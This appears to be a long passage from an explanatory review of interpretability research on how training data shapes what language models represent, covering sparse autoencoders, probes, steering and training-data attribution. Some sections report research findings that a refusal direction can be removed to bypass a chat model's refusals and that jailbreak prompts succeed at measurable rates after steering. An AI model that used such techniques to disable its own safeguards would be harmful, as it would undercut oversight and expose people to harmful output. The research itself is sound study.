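The average number of times a relation's subjects and answers occurred together had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone. Scores were consistently above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and answers had occurred together at least about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Snapshots of the OLMo models taken during training suggest that the total count matters rather than the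 stage of training, since relations common enough to pass the threshold early usually had a good linear map early. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish that.

Merullo and colleagues also trained a random forest on OLMo-7B to predict how often an answer appeared in the training text, using the quality of the linear maps and the model's confidence in the answer. They then applied the forest to GPT-J without using any counts from GPT-J's training text. The table shows how often the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count.

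| Predicted count, from OLMo to GPT-J | With linear maps | Confidence and accuracy only | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Subject and answer together | 76% | 66% | 57% |

In the other direction, from GPT-J to OLMo, the linear maps gave 49% for the answer alone, compared with 41% for guessing the average. For subject and answer together, they gave 68%, about the same as the 67% for guessing the average.

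Individual estimates can also be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text. The forest predicted 5,826 when the researchers measured the map on the fact that she is Prince William's mother, but 131 when they used the fact that she is Prince Harry's mother. The method can give a rough idea of which topics were common in undisclosed data, but not a reliable count for a single name.

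### Does toxic text make toxicity easier to remove?

Merullo and colleagues compared facts that already differed in frequency, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead changed how often toxic text appeared in the training data. Developers often filter out toxic text, but a model that has rarely seen any may represent toxicity poorly. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that heavily filtered models wrote toxic text less often but were worst at recognising it.

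Li and colleagues started with a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 kinds of sequence in four dimensions. They defined the *entanglement* of a feature as the largest overlap between its direction and any other:

entanglement of feature i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where each v is a direction of length 1. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart each have an entanglement of 0.5. For 12 directions in four dimensions, the average can't be lower than 0.43. When one group of sequences was rare in the training data, its entanglement was higher than that of the others. It fell towards their average, about 0.8, as the researchers added more examples.

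They then trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The forum's share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained each version twice. General knowledge changed little, with MMLU scores between 31.2% and 32.8%.

To measure how separable toxicity was, the researchers trained a probe on each attention head (a small component within a layer) to classify 8,960 statements as toxic or harmless. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher when forum text made up 25% of the training data than when there was none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18), but the model trained with forum text also had more heads on which the probe was especially accurate. Those heads matter most for *steering*, which means shifting the activations of selected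 heads along the probe's direction while the model generates text.

The researchers steered 30 heads at three strengths and had an automatic rater score the toxicity of the text from 0 to 100. They measured side effects by the loss on ordinary web text. The table compares the model trained only on filtered text with the one trained on 10% forum text.

| Steering | Filtered text only: toxicity | Filtered text only: loss | 10% forum text: toxicity | 10% forum text: loss |
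|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Adding forum text to the training data made the unsteered model more toxic. With weak steering, however, this model was less toxic than the strongly steered model trained only on filtered text, and its loss was much lower. Comparing the two at equal strength is less informative because strong steering damaged the model with forum text more. Above 10% forum text, the steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the model trained only on filtered text.

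Forum text also helped when models were trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, a common method. Toxicity after that training was 38.9 for the filtered model and 27.5 for the one with 10% forum text. The benefit was much smaller when the further training used good example answers, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. After strong steering, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers worked on the model with forum text in 38.5% of 200 cases, against 46% for the filtered model, but a gap that size could easily be chance.

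I think the steering result is good evidence that data composition affects how well one can control a model, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny transformer. In OLMo-1B they measured probe accuracy, which could improve for other reasons. Almost all the added toxic text came from one forum, so the model could have learned a direction for that forum's style. The probes and toxicity tests used text from other sources, so forum style is less likely to be the whole explanation.

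The best share of toxic text probably depends on the model and the data, and the researchers advise developers to find it by experiment. Anyone who can switch off the steering gets the more toxic model. If the model had learned dangerous knowledge rather than an offensive manner, being able to switch off the steering would defeat the purpose of the filters that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

### The diversity hypothesis

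Besides adding examples of a property, one can change the data by varying everything around it. In 2020, researchers who had examined an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels, proposed the *diversity hypothesis*. It holds that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. If the data vary little, the network can memorise particular cases instead of learning general features.

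The idea came from studying an agent trained on CoinRun, a game that randomises the layout of objects but uses only a few images and simple rules. In the middle layer of the network, the researchers found recognisable features that responded to objects such as coins, enemies and saws. The other layers were much harder to interpret. The object features also affected the agent's behaviour. When the researchers edited the network to block the saw feature, the share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the saws invisible instead raised that share to 32.2%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

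To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged how interpretable eight features of each agent were, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The table shows averages over the agents and judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
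| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is large, but the judgements were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess the number of training levels from other clues, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". They tried and failed to make the lowest-level features clearer by randomising the game's images.

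Later evidence on the hypothesis is mostly indirect. Results from Merullo and colleagues and from Li and colleagues suggest that a concept needs enough examples to get a clean direction, but neither group varied diversity while keeping the number of examples fixed. The misplaced-coin experiments by Langosco and colleagues show a limit to the benefits of diverse levels, since the training layouts varied but always had the coin at the end of the level.

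This makes the label "coin" uncertain in the earlier agent too. The researchers once saw its coin feature respond to a yellowish background shape next to a wall. They thought the shape had been mistaken for a coin, but a feature for the end of the level might also have responded to it. Diversity therefore has to include the particular features an interpreter wants to tell apart, which a large number of varied examples does not guarantee.

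### Inferring the data from the geometry, and the reverse

A network may represent the months in a circle because neighbouring months occurred together in its training text, but a circle can also form because the task requires one. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock face with 113 hours. The network's representations of the numbers formed circles even though no two numbers were correlated in the data. The network stored sines and cosines, which it used to do the addition.

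A network that learned to give the compass direction between pairs of American cities stored the cities' coordinates. A probe trained on some of the cities predicted the positions of others, explaining 98% of the variance. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the internal directions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

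The researchers suggest checking whether the arrangement of features matches which features occur together in the training data. Someone interpreting the network without that data can't check this directly, so they can't tell from the shape alone whether a circle comes from correlations in the data or from the task.

Clusters also need careful interpretation. In the Wikipedia networks, even words whose reconstruction explained less than 30% of their variance lay near related words. A medical term's position among other medical terms is therefore reasonable evidence about the contexts in which it appeared, but the network may still be unable to distinguish it from its neighbours.

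How a network arranges its features depends on its size and training as well as its data. Prieto and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same data, which had 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle. Models with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, those with six to ten arranged them in opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave them separate directions at right angles. The arrangement can also differ between groups of words in the same network. At one width, the months already had nearly separate directions, while the Roman numerals still lay in order.

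The frequency of facts in the training data is also an incomplete guide to what a model learns. The names of stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's training text. As expected from so few co-occurrences, the linear map for this relation was poor, with a causality score of 44%. Yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included a few examples, so it must have stored many of these facts in a form that a single linear map does not capture.

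## Do sparse autoencoders and probes describe the model or the data?

In the toy networks and the Wikipedia experiments, researchers knew which features existed and could compare each direction with the statistics of the data. With a language model, they first have to find the internal features, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a probe. Both tools are trained on the activations that a collection of text produces in the model, so their output depends on that text as well as on the model's own training data. To find out how much of the output comes from the model, researchers have kept the model fixed and changed the text used to train the tool, or replaced the model with an untrained copy.

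### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activations a from one place in the model and rewrites them in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is the list of latents. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc detects one latent, and each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction. The b terms are adjustable constants, and the function σ sets most of the latents to zero. Training minimises

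loss = ‖a − reconstruction‖² + λ Σ z

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which favours using few latents at a time. Newer versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents. A dictionary for a small chat model might have 32,768 latents, of which about 57 are active on a typical token.

A direction lowers a sparse autoencoder's loss if it helps reconstruct common activations with few latents, and the text determines which activations are common. How the model later uses the activations does not affect the loss.

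### One latent for two features

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a failure that follows from this. An SAE with fewer latents than the model has internal features can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing correlated features into one latent.

Suppose the model has two internal features, f1 and f2, each with strength 1 and with directions at right angles. In the text used to fit the SAE, f1 appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with f2 in 10%, and the rest contain neither. The feature f2 never appears without f1, much as a text about a dog is always about an animal. The SAE has a single latent and no sparsity penalty, and its encoder and decoder share one direction, at an angle θ from f1 towards f2. The expected error is

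0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

If the latent points exactly along f1, the error is 0.10, all of it from the inputs that contain f2. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when the latent tilts about 17 degrees toward f2, along f1 + 0.30 f2. This tilt raises the error on inputs with f1 alone from 0 to 0.08, but lowers it on inputs with both features from 1 to 0.45.

The angle depends only on how often the features occur together. If f1 appears alone in a share p of inputs and with f2 in a share q, the best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2q/p.

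| Share of f1's appearances that include f2 | Best angle from f1 | Direction of the latent | Activation on f2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3° | f1 + 0.05 f2 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 17° | f1 + 0.30 f2 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 32° | f1 + 0.62 f2 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 40° | f1 + 0.85 f2 | 0.65 |

The model is the same in every row and only the text differs, yet the latent changes from a nearly clean copy of f1 to an almost equal mixture. The last column shows what would happen on an input that was not in the fitting text.

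The SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained behaved as this calculation predicts. When f2 accompanied f1 20% of the time and never appeared otherwise, the single latent contained about a quarter as much of f2 as of f1, close to the formula's 0.24. A sparsity penalty did not help, because a mixed latent is active on the same inputs as a clean one. When f2 could also appear alone and the correlation was weak, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent contained a negative amount of f2, and the penalty again made no difference.

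### Why a larger dictionary is not a full solution

With two latents, the SAE separated features that were merely correlated. But if f2 never occurs without f1, a second latent leads to a different error, called *feature absorption*. If each latent represented one feature, both would have to be active whenever f1 and f2 occur together, for a total activation of 2. A second latent that points along f1 + f2 can reconstruct the same input alone with an activation of 1.41, which reduces the sparsity penalty. Training then pushes the first latent to zero whenever f2 is present.

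For example, a latent for American cities might not activate on New York or Detroit because those cities have latents of their own. The model could still represent Detroit as an American city. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, and a narrower one does the opposite.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, that part should shrink once a new latent represents the feature. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions, compared with a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. They then subtracted the movement expected along random directions.

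Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, with Meta's smaller Llama-3.2-1b as a check. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero at any size tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. In one case, a newly added latent responded to code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

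The measure shows that a latent's direction depends on which other latents the dictionary contains, but not that the new direction is the true one. A label based on a single dictionary therefore describes a latent whose direction would change if the dictionary were larger.

Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each small dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own. This reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight, so that the two errors partly cancelled. This improved most of their benchmark scores, but they do not expect it to remove either error completely.

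### Does the choice of text change what the dictionary contains?

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested this on the *refusal direction*, which earlier research had found in chat models. This direction largely controls whether a model declines a harmful request. Researchers calculate it by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones.

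The team trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. One used the Pile, a large public collection of web and other text, and the other used records of real conversations with chatbots. The two were about equally good by the usual measure. Each explained about 81% of the variance in activations on its own kind of text and 74–75% on the other kind.

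The chat and Pile dictionaries differed far more on refusal. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single chat latent did. The chat dictionary's most important latent for this task was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the Pile dictionary's top three was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers also removed the direction of each dictionary's best-matching latent from the model's activations and gave the model 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat latent's direction bypassed refusals more effectively than removing the Pile latent's, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

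They then fitted two more SAEs to the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The SAE fitted to the base model on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE fitted to the chat model on the Pile, so for this task the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

The Pile dictionary probably lacks a clean refusal feature because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, so a latent for them would hardly reduce the average reconstruction error. Someone with only that dictionary could have wrongly concluded that the model has no clean representation of refusal. The evidence comes from only one small model and one SAE per dataset, and the researchers suggest that a much larger dictionary trained on the Pile might also have found the feature.

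### The same text with a different seed

Dictionaries also vary when the text stays the same, because SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched the latents of each pair of SAEs one to one. They counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees).

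Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, they shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. The older kind of SAE, trained with a sparsity penalty, shared more latents across seeds than the TopK kind.

Many, but not all, of the unshared latents were hard to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

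Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others. Roughly half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. This overlap is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

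The unstable latents mattered less. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. A surveyor can describe positions in a flat field using axes that run north and east or north-east and north-west, and neither choice is more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 features in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter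 of the time.

About 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, so more text did not remove the problem. The directions of related words formed clusters in the Wikipedia networks, so features that occur together may often share a small region. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test whether co-occurrence causes the instability, and they caution that shared regions may not explain every unstable latent.

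### Which text gives repeatable latents, and how much?

One proposal is to fit the dictionary to text the model generates, so that the activations are ones it would normally produce. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model an empty prompt and collected about 100 million tokens in most cases. They compared dictionaries fitted to this text with dictionaries fitted to three sets of instructions and answers, using Pythia models not trained to follow instructions. The table shows the share of latents common to dictionaries trained with two different seeds.

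| Fitting text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

The model's own text gave a larger share of repeatable latents than unfamiliar text did, and the difference was clear for the larger model. It had no such advantage over ordinary web text. In five other models, the share of repeatable latents was lower with the model's own text than with the Pile, and in four of them it was also lower than with FineWeb, a filtered web dataset. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is already varied enough to cover what the models have learned.

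They also counted "fake features", latents that were active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Dictionaries fitted to the model's own text had fewer of these in five of seven models. The method needs no outside data, which is useful when a developer has not published the training text. But a model given an empty prompt may seldom write a harmful request, so a dictionary fitted to its output could miss refusal for the same reason the Pile dictionary did.

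SAEs need less data to preserve a model's predictions than to learn stable latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs fitted to 5, 25 and 50 million activations with references fitted to 500 million. By 25 million, the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. But for TopK-style dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that closely matched one in the reference was 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, it rose from 28% to 47%. Even two dictionaries fitted to all the same data would disagree on many latents, so these figures should not be judged against 100%.

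A looser match could be misleading. In one moderately similar pair, the description of the 5-million latent included cancer and other medical topics, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried keeping activations that were as different as possible from one another. This gave worse reconstructions than keeping activations at random, but better automatic description scores in 79% of comparisons. The method favoured unusually large activations, and those kept at the smallest budget were 29% larger than average. A dictionary can therefore become easier to describe as the activations used to fit it become less typical of the model.

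### Probes learn the correlations in their examples

A probe avoids some of these problems because the researcher chooses the property and labels the examples. But a probe is a classifier, and like any classifier it can learn a shortcut. If the true statements in its training set come from textbooks and the false ones from a forum, a probe for truth can succeed by detecting writing style.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a possible case of this. Probes trained on a model's activations identified which type of reasoning a question called for with 100% accuracy. When the researchers used regression to remove information about the source dataset, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations, accuracy fell to chance.

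The paper concludes that format explained the whole result, but this is stronger than the test allows. If each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, dataset and reasoning type would be perfectly correlated, like x1 and x2 at ρ = 1. Removing one would remove the other, even if the model did represent the type of reasoning. The drop to chance shows that these examples cannot settle the question. As further evidence, the paper reports that pushing the activations along the supposed reasoning direction did not have a clearly different effect from pushing them along 20 random directions.

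A better test changes one thing at a time. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) studied probes that detect factual errors in answers to medical questions. They rewrote 500 exam questions in four styles (textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial), labelled them by medical specialty, and added questions from two other exam collections. The direction that separated true from false answers was largely stable within medicine, but it sometimes failed when the collection changed. Differences in question format did not explain the failures. Mishra and colleagues infer that the probe's signal comes from the structure of the dataset as well as from medical knowledge.

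Some researchers try to remove such clues before training the probe. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes using the same language model and the same prompt to write all the examples for a concept, so that differences in source cannot reveal the label. This helps only with patterns the designers can control. Probes may also fail on inputs that are longer or more complex than their training data, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found with long documents and multi-turn conversations.

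### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers label a neuron or a latent by reading inputs from a corpus, and the choice of corpus can affect the label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron or a linear combination of activations in the language model BERT could seem to encode a single, simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex.

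"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and the narrowness of ordinary text collections. Each collection contains only a small part of all possible English sentences, and a neuron's top ten sentences are the ones in the collection that lie furthest along the neuron's direction. If a cluster of similar sentences lies there, the neuron will seem to represent whatever those sentences share, but another collection may have a different cluster in the same place.

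Reading the top examples from a single corpus therefore cannot show whether a neuron keeps the same meaning in other text. Similarly, a label given to an SAE latent based on one corpus may not hold in another.

### Dictionaries fitted to untrained networks

An interpretation that describes what a model has learned should disappear when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents. It then used each description to judge whether the marked words were the ones that activate the latent.

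In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Reconstruction measures showed a broadly similar pattern.

The control suggests why. An untrained network normally gives a word the same starting vector every time it appears, and later layers with random weights still preserve some of the difference between words. An SAE can then find a latent that responds to one particular word, and the description "responds to this word" will pass the test. Such a latent reflects real structure that was already in the text. The researchers also found some evidence that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, but they did not determine which effect is more important.

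The latents of trained and random models did differ in a way that the scores didn't measure. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has zero entropy. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers contain more abstract features. Most latents in random models continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. The researchers argue that a high average description score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned something from a trained model, though they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from one.

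Repeatability was a better test than the scores of automatic descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to a trained GPT-2 and to one with random weights, and found many latents that were stable across seeds in the trained model but few in the random one. Automatic descriptions of the random model's latents could still score highly.

### Data, computation or the researcher?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, list this question as an open problem for interpretability. Structure that researchers find in a model's activations may be a surface pattern in the input data, may reveal how the model processes those inputs, or may exist mainly in the researchers' minds. They recommend comparing a trained model with its randomly initialized version, and testing an interpretation on data unlike the data that suggested it.

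No single control is enough, as the latent along f1 + 0.30 f2 shows. If f1 and f2 are two particular words, an SAE fitted to an untrained network might find a similar latent, which would suggest that the latent describes the text. If they are abstract concepts, the untrained network's SAE should not find it. Changing the seed would not reveal the mixing in either case, because the direction depends on the fitting text, and the error is lowest at 17 degrees whatever the starting weights.

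Changing the corpus would expose this, because the latent would turn to 40 degrees if f2 accompanied f1 three-quarters of the time in the new text. A more direct check is to write inputs that contain f2 without f1 and see whether the latent activates. Biderman and colleagues describe the general form of this test, which is to keep the supposed mechanism intact, break the competing shortcuts, and check whether the interpretation predicts what the model does.

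Researchers can also remove the latent's direction from the activations and observe the model's behaviour, as Kissane and colleagues did with refusal. A change shows that the direction affects the behaviour, which neither a description score nor a probe's accuracy can show. It does not justify the label, because removing f1 + 0.30 f2 also removes some of f2, and either feature could have caused the change.

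Even structure that training produced may be of little use for explaining how the finished model works. Some image networks contain neurons that respond to a single class of object, and these once looked like ideal units for interpretation. Later experiments found that such neurons harm performance. Biderman and colleagues cite work that explains the neurons as leftovers from early training, and they prefer evidence from the training process. In one example, researchers found that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improves. They confirmed that the representation contributed to the improvement by changing when it appeared.

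## Can behaviour be traced back to particular training examples?

Instead of examining what a model represents, researchers can ask which training examples made it behave as it does. Strictly, training data attribution compares the model with one retrained without those examples. If S is a set of examples and f measures a behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, then

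effect of S = f(model trained on everything) − f(model trained without S)

Both terms vary with the random seed, so a fair measurement needs several runs of each. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish removing the examples from giving them slightly more weight and from replacing them with something else. An estimate of the effect of one change does not tell us the effect of another. The most common methods estimate the effect of a tiny change in weight, although their users usually want to know the effect of removal.

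### Why copies hide each other

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is also its answer to some question, and the right answer is 1. The training set contains k identical examples that teach this answer, and a small penalty pulls w towards 0. Training minimises

½ k (w − 1)² + ½ λ w²

which gives w = k/(k + λ). If λ is 0.1, two copies give w = 0.95, one copy gives 0.91 and no copies give 0. Removing either copy lowers the answer by 0.04, but removing both lowers it by 0.95. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, so does the effect of removing one copy. A method that scores examples one at a time would report that neither copy matters, and it would be right about each of them.

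Real examples do not have to be identical for this to happen. Thousands of polite answers on different subjects all teach politeness. Scoring sets of examples would avoid the problem, but 25,000 examples form 312 million pairs, and scoring pairs would not be enough.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang brought *influence functions* from statistics to deep learning in 2017. The method scores a training example z against a query q, a test case that shows the behaviour:

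score(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss on one example changes with each weight. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If z counts slightly more in training, the model's weights move by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹∇L(z). The H⁻¹ term makes this movement larger in directions where the loss curves less. A positive score means training on z lowers the loss on q.

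The two-feature example, where H is the covariance matrix of x1 and x2, shows why the Hessian matters when features are correlated. Suppose ρ = 0.9, the query has x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, and the model makes the same error on two training examples. One is typical, with both features at 1. The other is rarer, with x1 = ½ and x2 = −½. Without the Hessian, their scores are in the ratio 1 to 0.5, so the typical example looks more important. With the Hessian, the ratio is 0.53 to 5, and the rare example ranks higher because it helps to separate the two features.

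The formula does not account for redundancy. In the example with two copies, it predicts that removing both would lower the answer by 0.045, about a twentieth of the true effect.

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can compute or invert it. *EK-FAC*, which Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023, approximates each layer's part of the Hessian separately by combining two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces 280 trillion numbers with 34 million. A further pass over the data corrects the approximation's eigenvalues.

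The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but language model training rarely does. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the usual fixes move the method away from the removal effect it is supposed to estimate.

### Following the training run

Some methods replay the training run instead of relying only on the finished model. They estimate what would have happened if the optimiser had skipped example z at one step t:

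effect ≈ η ∇L(q)ᵀ [(I − ηH) … (I − ηH)] ∇L(z)

The gradient of z is taken at step t and the gradient of q at the end of training. The brackets contain one factor for each step in between, computed from the Hessian at that step, and together these factors carry the change in the weights forward. They are the same factors, 1 − η × eigenvalue, as in gradient descent on x1 and x2. With ρ = 0.9 and the step size from that example, a change in the sum of the two weights disappears at the next step, while a third of a shift from one weight to the other remains after 20 steps.

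*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with actual retraining. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most modern models use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each weight's updates. The researchers derived a formula for AdamW. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

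| Model and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Small image network, 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small image network, 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the correct optimiser improved the estimates in every case, but they remained poor at higher learning rates. They also got worse the more training followed the skipped example, because each step adds some error. Examples from early in a long run are therefore the hardest to score.

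Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of one early example directly. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models, eight seeds for each of four conditions. At step 200 of 9,536, they either replaced one of the batch's 256 rows with text containing a 194-token passage or left the batch unchanged. Runs with the same seed had identical weights until then. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of two fluent passages predicted it better than models that had seen the other. The difference was 0.039 nats of loss per token for one passage and 0.044 for the other, and it appeared in all eight seeds.

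By the end of training, they could detect neither difference. For the first passage, the test would have detected an effect of the original size, so most of that effect must have faded. For the second, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was 0.079 nats, so the original effect could have persisted unnoticed. Later training can evidently erase what a model learned from an example, in which case the example has little effect on the finished model's behaviour.

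### Scoring examples by what they contain

Other methods score training documents without estimating the effect of training on them. A probe can score each document by how far the model's activations on it lie along a direction for the behaviour. A second language model can judge how likely each document is to encourage the behaviour. Search-engine formulas such as *BM25* rank documents by the words they share with the query.

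All these methods find examples that resemble the behaviour, but those examples may not have caused it. The direct way to check is to remove them and retrain the model.

### Removing the examples behind a chatbot's habits

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported an experiment of this kind on OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. They started from a version that had finished pretraining and *mid-training*, a 100-billion-token stage with a lot of mathematics, code and instruction-following. They then used *supervised fine-tuning* (training on example prompts and answers). To save compute, they used about 25,000 examples, 1% of the public fine-tuning set, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

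They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an argument
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favouring the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

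For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, a probe, a judge, and methods that compare how fine-tuning shifts the activations. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and scored its answers to 100 questions. As a baseline, they removed the same number of examples at random.

For six of the seven behaviours, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Probe-based removal seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on everything. In one longer test, the researchers kept removing examples of two-sided answers in the order the judge had ranked them, and the behaviour declined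 no faster than under random removal.

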